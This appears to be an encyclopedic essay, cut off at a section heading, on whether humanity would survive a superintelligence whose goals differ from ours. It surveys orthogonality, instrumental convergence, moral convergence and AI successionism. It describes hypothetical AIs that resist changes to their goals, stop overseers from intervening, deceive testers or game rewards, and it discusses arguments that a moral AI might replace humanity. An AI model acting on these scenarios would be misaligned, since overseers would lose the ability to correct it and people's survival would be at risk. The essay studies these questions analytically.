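# Would humanity survive superintelligent AI whose goals differ from ours?

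## What the question asks and how the argument runs

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform the best humans in practically every intellectual field. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note a marked rise in the number of efforts openly aiming to build it, including by Meta and Alibaba. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have worried that people might lose control of such a machine, and that it might end the human species if its goals were unlike ours. The most careful version of this worry is that if AI systems far more capable than people pursue goals that people do not share, nothing guarantees that people survive.

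The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the term in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) for an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills among these fields, along with wisdom and creativity in science. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it could only play chess. The scientific community achieves things no single scientist could, but it does not qualify either, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect (nobody can hold a conversation with it) and does worse than one person in many fields. The inclusion of social skills matters because a machine that met the definition would bargain and persuade better than any politician, as well as do better physics.

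A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps achieve a final goal. For a chess program, winning is the final goal and keeping the queen is usually an instrumental one. Saying that a machine has goals need not imply that it feels anything. The commentator Mike Brock, a critic of much talk about superintelligence, observes in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026) that a system can select actions that lead toward an outcome without feeling any concern for it. The argument requires only this engineering sense of "goal", in which a heat-seeking missile has one.

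An AI is misaligned when its final goals differ from those that its makers, or people generally, want it to have. Developers already apply the word to existing systems. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Such tests show how a model behaves, and its goals have to be inferred from that. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began using the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets doing so. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports his view that a machine cannot be perfectly aligned with people. If he is right, every powerful AI will be misaligned to some degree, and whether people survive depends on how its goals differ from theirs.

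### Overlapping, indifferent and hostile goals

An AI's goals may partly overlap with ours. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, gives two examples. A system told to end world hunger might kill people when they become hungry, and a system told to cure cancer might run forced experiments on an enormous scale. Both systems would achieve something people want, but they would cause harm because their instructions left out everything else people care about. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food. The technical name is perverse instantiation, and Prinzing argues in *Friendly superintelligent AI* that most of the final goals we could give an AI are open to it. In a milder form of overlap, the AI gives human welfare some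 weight but not much.

An AI could also be indifferent, giving human welfare no weight, for or against. The standard example is a machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. In Burden et al.'s retelling, the system works out that it could make more paperclips by converting the Earth, inhabitants included, into a paperclip factory, and that its overseers would try to stop it once they noticed. Since being stopped would mean fewer paperclips, it has reason to prevent their interference.

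Burden et al. explain why a more limited goal, such as making one million paperclips and then shutting down safely, may not solve the problem. The system can never be quite certain that it has made a million, because it might have miscounted or suffered a hardware fault. Each recount slightly raises the probability of success. If success is the system's only goal, it will use any amount of resources for that slight increase, and will end up using the whole planet to count paperclips.

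Paperclips are only an example of how a goal that is harmless in itself can be lethal when a machine pursues it, even without malice. The example assumes that the machine pushes the probability or quantity of its goal as high as it can. Burden et al. point out that humans are generally intelligent and do not obviously behave like that, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would. They add that giving a machine such a goal would not guarantee a planet-wide paperclip factory.

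Finally, a system's goals can be opposed to ours, so that it treats human survival as a bad outcome. A person who wanted humanity gone might build that aim into a machine on purpose. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a long survey of research directions, includes scenarios in which developers voluntarily deploy an AI that people cannot survive. The argument about guarantees relies little on hostility, because something has to make a system hostile, whereas a system will be indifferent to people if nobody succeeds in making it care about them.

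### Extinction and disempowerment

Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not it survives. Much writing on AI conflates this with extinction, but Critch and Krueger's definitions separate the two. They call an AI system prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if every member agreed to try. An unsurvivable AI is a prepotent one whose deployment would "bring about conditions under which the human species is unable to survive".

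Prepotence is close to disempowerment but slightly weaker, since people might still have some ability to steer a change they could not stop. Unsurvivability means involuntary extinction. Critch and Krueger mostly set aside the odd possibility that humanity could save itself at every stage but never does.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" uses "misaligned prepotent AI" and "unsurvivable AI" to mean the same thing, so by definition humanity could not survive a misaligned prepotent AI. If "misaligned" instead means having final goals that differ from ours, survival is an open question, because a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, keep some people in a reserve, or leave for another part of the solar system.

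Amadori and colleagues instead group experts who expect extinction with those who expect civilisation to collapse but some people to survive, and those who expect permanent subjugation. They call this combined view the "extinction doctrine" because extinction is the most common prediction and, they argue, the other outcomes are comparably grave and irreversible. This grouping may be sensible for policy, but it is a poor one for asking about survival, because experts who expect subjugation expect people to survive.

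Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, was more careful when he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, carried his statement. He expects that if companies build superintelligence without much stronger alignment, people will permanently lose control of it, and he thinks most people may well die if that happens. This is still not a prediction of extinction, since some people would survive.

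### What a guarantee demands

The question assumes that a superintelligence exists and that its final goals differ from ours. A guarantee of survival is a reason that rules out human extinction in every case these assumptions allow. A great many possible systems fit the assumptions, and one case in which humanity goes extinct is enough to show that survival isn't guaranteed.

"Survival is not guaranteed" is a weak claim. Suppose that a thousand different superintelligences were possible, and that 999 would leave people in peace while one would cause extinction. Survival would not be guaranteed, but if each were equally likely to be the one somebody builds, the chance of extinction would be only one in a thousand. "Extinction is likely" needs a chance above one half, and "extinction is nearly certain" needs a chance close to one. Evidence that a large class of systems would spare people, for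 example, can refute the strongest claim without refuting the weakest.

The weak claim is not trivial, even though bridges also come without a guarantee in this sense and people drive over them. Some popular reasons for confidence would amount to guarantees if they were sound. One is that any sufficiently intelligent being would see that killing people is wrong. Another is that engineers will prove their systems safe before switching them on. A well-described counterexample bears directly on reasons of that kind, provided the assumptions really allow it, but merely saying that anything might happen does not.

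Critch and Krueger separate claims of different strengths. They grant that surviving a prepotent AI is logically possible, but hold that humanity most likely would not survive an *arbitrarily generated* one, much as it would not survive on an arbitrarily generated planet. They decline to estimate the danger from the AI that people will actually build, because that depends on how carefully people build it and how well they coordinate. Nobody proposes to pick an AI at random, so the claim about arbitrary systems does not settle whether humanity would survive the ones people build.

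Public debate is much less precise. In November 2026 Christiano said in one of the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he thought an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the remark in full, but its headline drops the "I think" and extends the claim to every reader. Even the original claim is weaker than it sounds, because the most likely of many possible causes of death can still be well under 50% likely. It also concerns the deaths of individuals, not human extinction.

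Another account of the lecture, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026), went further. It quotes Christiano as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment keeps people from normal life, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. Wilkins's own paraphrase drops the "maybe" and says that within months accidents involving AI *will* be the most likely thing to kill people. Christiano also put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers took the fastest and easiest route available. Wilkins opens by calling a coin toss perhaps the best odds on offer, which turns a figure for the reckless case into one for the good case. Constantin (2026) put a different number in the headline of *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Ten per cent for a takeover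 and twenty for death, enslavement or collateral damage are compatible because they describe different events, but a reader who sees only the headlines could hardly know that.

Advocates of the strong claims can also blur the difference between those claims and weaker ones. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation long concerned with this danger. They begin with a one-sentence statement, signed by many senior AI scientists, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A few lines later they write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They present this as their own belief, but the signatories had endorsed only the first, much weaker sentence. Two of MIRI's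 leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, later published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states outright the claim that extinction is nearly certain.

### The argument in five premises

The case against a guarantee runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence could have final goals that give human survival no weight.
2. Neither greater intelligence nor training reliably corrects this.
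3. Many such goals make it useful to take what people need in order to live, or to remove people as obstacles.
4. A superintelligence that set about doing so could succeed.
5. Nothing else reliably stops it.

Therefore, human survival is not guaranteed.

Premise 1 rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Premise 3 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful. Premise 5 covers the remaining reasons for hope, such as trade between people and machines, some leftover concern for people, or a mathematical proof of safety.

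Premises 1, 3 and 4 are about what could happen, and things that are possible separately may not be possible together. A coin can land heads or tails, but not both on one toss. Someone might accept that an AI could be indifferent to people and that an AI could overpower humanity, but deny that one AI could be both indifferent and that powerful, arguing that whatever made it so capable would also teach it to value people. Premise 2 is meant to block that reply. A critic who wants to restore the guarantee must therefore find a connection between the premises that the argument leaves out, or show that one of them is false in every case.

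The same argument supports "extinction is likely" only if each premise is strengthened from *could* to *probably would*, and the doubts about each premise then compound. Suppose somebody gives each of the five strengthened premises a 90% chance of being true, taking the earlier ones as given. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. Being 95% sure of the conclusion by this route requires being about 99% sure of each premise. (Extinction might also happen by a route the five premises leave out, so these figures are closer to a minimum than to a full estimate.) The weak conclusion requires only one possible case in which all five premises hold together.

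MIRI's own list is an example of this hardening. Bensinger and colleagues write that superintelligent AI is *very likely* to exhibit goal-oriented behaviour and *very likely* to pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. Yudkowsky has also used a list of premises to locate disagreement, asking the economist Bryan Caplan which statements he denied. Caplan (2016) replied point by point. He conceded that AIs are not "automatically nice", but complained that the rest of that first item was too full of jargon to judge. So someone can be sceptical about AI risk without rejecting premise 1.

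Premise 4 follows largely from the definition of superintelligence. If a machine is far better than the best human beings at strategy, invention and persuasion, people should expect to lose a contest that depends on those skills. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop technologies including weapons probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power. But the definition covers only intellect, and power also depends on which machines the system can reach, how long it has before anyone notices, and whether its opponents have capable AI of their own. Brock presses this objection and asks how a machine's accomplishments would turn into power over people who may oppose it.

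Critch and Krueger think an AI could become unstoppable through any of several abilities narrower than superintelligence, so their argument doesn't rely on the definition. These abilities are research and engineering beyond the combined efforts of the world's top experts, self-replication too fast for civilisation to respond, and skill at manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. Similarly, a virus can destroy a large animal without being cleverer than it, because the virus only has to get past the immune system. If Critch and Krueger are right, something like premise 4 could be true of systems well short of superintelligence.

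Some people doubt that superintelligence will ever exist. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over some or most human work without bringing radically new powers that would upend military and economic life. Burden et al. recall that the astronomer Martin Rees, in an early book on threats to humanity, placed two thinkers who predicted runaway machine intelligence "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Such doubt lowers the overall probability of extinction by AI, but it does not affect the answer to the conditional question of what happens if somebody does build a superintelligence. Asking that question also doesn't commit anyone to a date. Yudkowsky (2015) says in *The Value Loading Problem* that being concerned about superintelligence does not mean thinking it will happen soon.

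### From Good to the gorillas

People have worried about losing control of machines since the early days of computing. Alan Turing said in 1951 that at some stage we would have to expect the machines to take control, a passage that Critch and Krueger reprint. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

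Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers often quote that sentence without its closing proviso, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was still hopeful in the 1965 paper, which he opened by declaring that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award, which Barrat later found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and thought that international competition would make a machine takeover impossible to prevent.

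Good's proviso doesn't explain why a machine might not be docile. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom offered an answer with the example of a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and he warned more generally against assuming that artificial minds would be like human ones. He assumed that designers would specify the machine's original motivations. Developers now train their systems instead, which makes it harder to know what goals they have instilled.

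Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued more broadly that it is a mistake to ask what "AIs" will "want", because possible minds vary far more than human minds do, and what is true of one design may not be true of another. This undermines both guarantees based on how intelligent beings in general behave and confident predictions of doom. Yudkowsky called inferring what a powerful intelligence will do from what it could do the "giant cheesecake fallacy", and the inference is equally fallacious whether the prediction is extinction or paradise.

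In *Human Compatible* (2019), which a Cato Institute review quotes at length, Russell observes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what we "deign to allow". The "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Cocke (2026), in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*, finds the same comparison earlier, in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), where Bostrom writes that the fate of the gorillas depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

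Brock objects that the gorilla comparison conveys helplessness without explaining which capacities would produce it. The objection is fair if the comparison is the only support for premise 4. The comparison works better as an illustration, because it shows that a difference in intelligence *can* leave one species at another's mercy without anyone planning it. Strictly, it is an example of disempowerment rather than extinction, since gorillas are still alive. They survive partly because some people care what happens to them, and premise 1 allows for a superintelligence that would not care at all what happens to us.

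## Whether greater intelligence would bring moral concern for people

Some people protect gorillas because they think it would be wrong to let gorillas die out. We might naturally expect a mind much better than ours to understand at least as much about right and wrong, and to leave people alone for similar reasons. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued against this expectation in a paper. His online draft, *General purpose intelligence*, describes the view informally: "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". If this view is correct, no AI can stay both superintelligent and indifferent to people, and the argument against a guarantee fails at its second premise.

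### The orthogonality thesis

The usual reason for doubting that greater intelligence would bring moral concern for people is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". On this view, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

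Bostrom's argument depends heavily on defining "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Searching for the best plan is the same sort of task whatever the goal, so getting better at it does not favour one goal over another. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be a superb planner.

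Bostrom writes "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system has no room for a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, the finished version of his paper, goes further and calls the thesis false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that checking them would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. None of these exceptions helps people, because a goal that leaves out human welfare is usually simpler than one that includes it and need not mention intelligence.

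Armstrong's defence of the remaining thesis begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises any reward signal equally well. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking it to design a machine that could exist and would pursue the same goal. If AIXI would succeed, a highly capable machine with that goal is physically possible, even though AIXI itself is not. To deny the thesis, someone has to name a goal that no designer could give to a capable machine, not even a whole society with a million years to try.

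It is harder to show that people could build such a machine, and Armstrong concedes that he hasn't proved it. His best argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose we connect an oracle to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI asks the oracle which of its options would produce the most paperclips and takes that one, so the pair behaves like a superintelligence with the same goal. Anyone who thinks that all superintelligences become moral must hold that nobody could build an oracle, or that every oracle would refuse to help or would mislead its user. A moral oracle might well refuse to help exterminate people, but every oracle that anyone could build would have to refuse or mislead, even if its makers worked hard to prevent that. Armstrong points out that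 designers with immoral goals would use every trick they had to stop their AI from becoming moral.

### Possible minds and likely minds

Every combination of intelligence and moral concern could be possible, with some combinations rare. Height and weight are similar, since almost any adult height can go with almost any adult weight, but tall people are heavier on average. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes some of the confusion about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to its name, because many people with statistical training read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". The thesis does not imply that intelligence and moral concern are uncorrelated. Bostrom says in a footnote that it is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence some particular goal might be very hard in practice.

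*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay written for a contest on AI risk, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at length. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin, but he doubts that this is likely. He thinks that when intelligence and goals diverge this much, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart". If they were unrelated in practice, he reasons, teaching people whose values differ from yours would only make them better at pursuing the wrong things, and you should prefer them to stay ignorant. Aaronson thinks knowledge does tend to make people morally better, so he rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. Another forum post, *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, opens its case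 with the same thought.

Aaronson's argument is reasonable when applied to people. Nearly everyone who enters a school already has some capacity for sympathy, and learning how other people live gives them more people to sympathize with. Education might not have that effect on a mind that had no sympathy to begin with. Even among people, the pattern has terrible exceptions. Armstrong lists scientists with widely differing ethics, including the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. Such a list can't measure a correlation, but Aaronson's argument can't rule out exceptions either, and he doesn't claim that it does. Whether an AI picks up something like sympathy from the human writing it learns from depends more on its training than on its intelligence.

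Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* describes a mechanism, proposed by the philosopher Peter Railton, that would make Aaronson's correlation more than a human accident. Learning which features of a situation matter for knowledge and learning which matter ethically may depend on each other. If so, removing a capable system's ethical sensitivity would damage its other abilities. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. He claims only that moral sensitivity might develop by default, not that every superintelligence must be moral.

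*Orthogonality is expensive* argues on engineering grounds that a system able to pursue any goal equally well takes far more resources to build than one specialised for some goals, so real systems will lie somewhere between the two. This may well be true, but it gives little reason to expect moral concern for people, because an AI's abilities could be closely tied to a goal such as winning at financial markets and have no connection with ethics.

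### Whether "intelligence" means the same thing throughout

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) argue that the whole case for danger depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. The case, as they reconstruct it, has two premises. The first is the singularity claim, that AI will come to exceed human intelligence and escape human control. It needs *general* intelligence, the broad kind that people have. The second, the orthogonality thesis, needs only *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. General intelligence includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are sensible, and they argue that a mind with that ability could notice that making paperclips forever is not worthwhile. Müller and Cannon conclude that if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout, at least one premise is false.

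The charge is fair against anyone who uses "intelligence" to mean everything admirable about the human mind when predicting what AI will achieve, but mere calculation when predicting what AI will want. It is weaker against the argument in five premises, which can use the narrow meaning throughout because the abilities that Critch and Krueger thought could make an AI unstoppable are all instrumental skills. Armstrong nearly does this, and suggests "efficiency" as a better word. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

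A superintelligence would, almost by definition, be able to reconsider its goals, since moral philosophy is one of the fields in which it would outperform the best humans. But Dung argues that it could have this ability without having a reason to change its goals. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips will judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result, and there would nearly always be fewer. Bostrom makes the same point about agents in general, with some exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because one of its final goals was to become compassionate. In each case, the reason for the change comes from a goal the agent already has.

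People sometimes revise their deepest aims, and Dung has to explain why a superintelligence would not. He suggests that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. This is not very convincing, because people lose their faith or abandon a lifelong ambition, and it is hard to see all such changes as new ways to get food and oxygen. His better suggestion is that training may fix an AI's goals by a process that has nothing to do with its reasoning, and that humans may differ from AI in this respect.

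In "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017), the philosopher Steve Petersen tries to explain what could motivate a superintelligence to be moral. A machine that must learn complex final goals, rather than being given simple ones, has to reason about what its own goals are. Petersen thinks a superintelligence would see especially clearly that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so its reasoning about its own goals could turn out to be ethical reasoning. The idea is attractive because it does not require the machine to care about morality at the start. But it applies only to machines whose goals are complex and unsettled, since a machine with a simple, settled goal does not need to work out what its goal is. Petersen concludes only that things may not be as bad as Bostrom fears.

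### The case for moral convergence

Moral convergence is the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents come to hold the same correct moral values and act on them. It would protect people only if four things were true.

1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would find them.
3. Knowing them would motivate it.
4. They favour keeping people alive.

The best reason for believing in moral truths is that some moral claims seem as certain as anything we know. Torturing a child for fun is wrong, and it would still be wrong if everybody came to approve of it. But this certainty has another explanation. Creatures that cared for their young left more descendants, so we would find cruelty to children horrifying whether or not it was objectively wrong. Dung cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, in which about 65% accepted or leaned toward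 moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 26% favoured anti-realism. Majority support makes realism a respectable view, but there is too much disagreement among specialists for it to guarantee that a superintelligent AI would care about people.

If moral truths exist and people have found some of them, a being that reasons better than any philosopher should find more. Dung notes that moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know such truths, plays only a small part in current debate. The best objection comes again from evolution. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what it would mean for AI if the evolutionary origins of our values challenge our grounds for holding them. If natural selection gave us our moral starting points without regard to their truth, a machine that learned ethics from us would inherit them, and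 better reasoning would not make them reliable. It is unclear what could expose a bad premise in ethics the way an experiment can in physics.

A superintelligence might also never try to find out what is morally right. A paperclip maximiser has good reason to study what people believe is right, because that helps it predict them, but it has much less reason to ask whether those beliefs are true.

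The step from knowledge to motivation rests on a view called moral internalism. In its strong form, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Internalists think it would be odd if someone said "I know this is terribly wrong" and that made no difference to what they wanted to do. Dung credits the statistician Olle Häggström with pointing out that realism, internalism and the denial of moral scepticism together seem to imply that a superintelligence must be moral. Each of those views has plenty of defenders, but fewer philosophers hold all three. In the same survey, 41% of metaethicists favoured internalism and 45% favoured its rival, externalism. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would accept both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists,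 so the true figure is probably lower.

Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that they motivate unless something else outweighs them. For example, a person can be sincerely moved by the thought that eating meat is wrong and still order steak. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and other things might outweigh its moral motives. Bostrom similarly argues that even if beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent may have standing desires strong enough to override them, or may be very intelligent without ever acquiring the relevant beliefs.

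The philosopher Alan Gewirth gave an older and different argument for moral motivation in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being in order to act, and so must claim a right to them. Consistency then requires granting the same right to every other agent. Armstrong mentions a researcher, A. Kornai, who used this argument as a starting point for the morality of AI. If the argument worked, it would bind every rational agent and protect people, since people are agents too. Its weak point is the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. A machine may need electricity and take steps to secure it without supposing that anybody owes it electricity. If it claims no right for itself, it can grant none to us without being inconsistent.

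Even the claim that looks easiest to establish, that the moral truths favour human survival, is open to dispute. Nearly every moral tradition forbids killing people who want to live, and extinction by violence would kill all of them. But some serious moral theories appear to recommend replacing humanity if something better could take its place.

### An expert who does not care

A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong and give students wise advice about their dilemmas, yet feel no inclination to be kind. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, and Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples. An externalist would say that the professor knows the moral truth but doesn't care about it. A strong internalist would say that the professor doesn't sincerely judge cruelty to be wrong, and uses "wrong" to mean roughly what other people call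 wrong.

Neither description makes the professor less dangerous. Dung applies this point to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism does not rule this out. It implies only that the machine was not making a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

The example poses a dilemma for moral convergence. If people can know moral truths without being moved by them, then a superintelligence could know them all and remain indifferent. If genuine moral knowledge includes being moved, as internalists hold, then a superintelligence with that knowledge would be moved by it, but superb reasoning may not be enough to acquire it, because the professor lacks it despite reasoning well.

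A critic could still answer this argument by showing that the professor's condition must make a mind less capable. Dung sees this as the main task for critics of orthogonality, who need to show that an agent must have particular final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. Railton's evidence about psychopaths is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from human brains, in which one fault can easily cause two deficits. A shared cause in humans would not show that every possible design links the two.

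Evidence from existing AI mostly suggests that greater intelligence would not bring moral concern for people. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to maximise a numerical reward. Dung observes that they can make systems very good at maximising almost any reward they choose, provided it does not come too rarely for the system to learn from. Systems that play video games often become very skilled at collecting points without playing the game as intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the broad range of abilities that a superintelligence needs. If only a few kinds of reward could, that would limit the goals a superintelligence could have, but nothing yet suggests that the remaining goals would be moral.

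### A moral machine that would replace us

Even if a superintelligence found the moral truths and always acted on them, people would still not be safe, because it might conclude that other beings should take their place.

Total utilitarianism is the view that we ought to bring about the greatest sum of well-being, no matter whose it is. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. In his essay *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. He is worried about people who reason this way, but a machine could too.

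Hendrycks earlier imagined one world with a billion people living joyful lives and another with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. The second world has 100,000 AIs for every person in the first, so its total well-being is larger as long as each AI has more than a hundred-thousandth of a person's well-being. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom connect such cases with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains far more from any sacrifice than the victims lose. They argue that digital minds could outdo people in several ways besides numbers.

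The advantage need not be large. Suppose that a unit of resources always produces 1 unit of well-being when people use it and 1.01 when AIs do. Each unit moved from people to AIs then raises total well-being by 0.01, so the total is highest when people have nothing left.

The problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, considers AIs that get far more well-being than people from the same resources. He finds that if we ought always to produce the best outcome, every existing theory on which well-being is all that makes a world good implies that those AIs should get all the resources. Hong thinks AI should not replace humanity, so he proposes a new theory to avoid this result. A human philosopher can reasonably treat the result as evidence against a theory, but a superintelligence would do so only if the result also seemed wrong to it.

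Some thoughtful people do not think it would be wrong for AI to cause human extinction. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, and has called it arrogant to think that our form of life should last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book. According to *Can human extinction due to AI be justified as good*, a forum discussion, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks we should embrace a universe of blissful robots. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a journalist's definition of "AI successionists" as people who believe that AIs could become our moral superiors and should inherit the world, even if we go extinct. Since moral reflection has led some humans to this conclusion,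 it is hard to insist that superhuman reflection never could.

Utilitarians have answered Hendrycks in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of his essay. One commenter says that a utilitarian can want people to survive and stay in control, because AIs may have no well-being, may suffer, or may fail to create a flourishing future. The same commenter complains that Hendrycks treats impartiality as mistaken merely because he dislikes where it leads, and adds that slave owners would also have disliked where it led. Another points out that an AI with arbitrary goals would not maximise anyone's well-being, so a utilitarian has no reason to hurry to build one.

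These are good reasons for a utilitarian at an AI company to be cautious today. They give a moral superintelligence less reason for caution, because most of them depend on our ignorance. A superintelligence might work out whether AIs can be happy, and if they can, the utilitarian case for keeping people would lose its main support. The remark about slave owners even supports Hendrycks, because if morality sometimes requires a powerful group to give up what it values most, we can't assume it will never require this of us.

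*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a blog post attacking the alternative theory that Hendrycks prefers, draws a more useful distinction between claiming that a world full of AIs is better than a world full of people and claiming that anyone should replace one with the other. Many moral theories forbid killing even when it would lead to a better world. If one of those theories is true, a perfectly moral superintelligence would not kill us. But a machine more persuasive than any politician could still cause extinction by encouraging people to have fewer children in each generation until there were none, and it is far from obvious that this would violate anybody's rights.

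Dung remarks in a footnote that if human extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Perhaps so, but a guarantee of survival concerns only whether extinction would happen, not whether it would be a tragedy.

The difference has practical consequences, because some people already want to give a good enough AI the final say. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has rejected the idea. Handing over control would disempower people but need not end in extinction. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) reports the blogger Scott Alexander's view that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, all we should do is ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit.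 Whether that arrangement would include people would depend on what benevolence, fully worked out, implies about us.

### What a guarantee from morality would require

Moral convergence would guarantee human survival only if it held for every possible superintelligence, including those whose makers tried to prevent it. Each machine would have to discover the moral truths, not just be capable of discovering them, and those truths would have to outweigh its other final goals. The truths would also have to rule out human extinction by any means, however gentle, even if other beings could make better use of the Earth.

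An AI that reached the right moral view only after years of reflection could also do irreparable harm in the meantime. To prevent this, it would have to develop moral concern before it became able to destroy humanity, and it might gain that ability well before it became superintelligent. Nobody has shown that moral insight develops that early, and the arguments for realism and internalism have no bearing on when it would.

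Weaker convergence would still improve our chances. If Aaronson and Railton are right that capable minds usually acquire some moral concern as they learn, then few of the minds people are likely to build would care only about paperclips. If that concern was for people and was strong enough to affect the machines' behavior, this would count heavily against the claim that extinction is nearly certain.

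## Whether training on human text and feedback gives AI human goals

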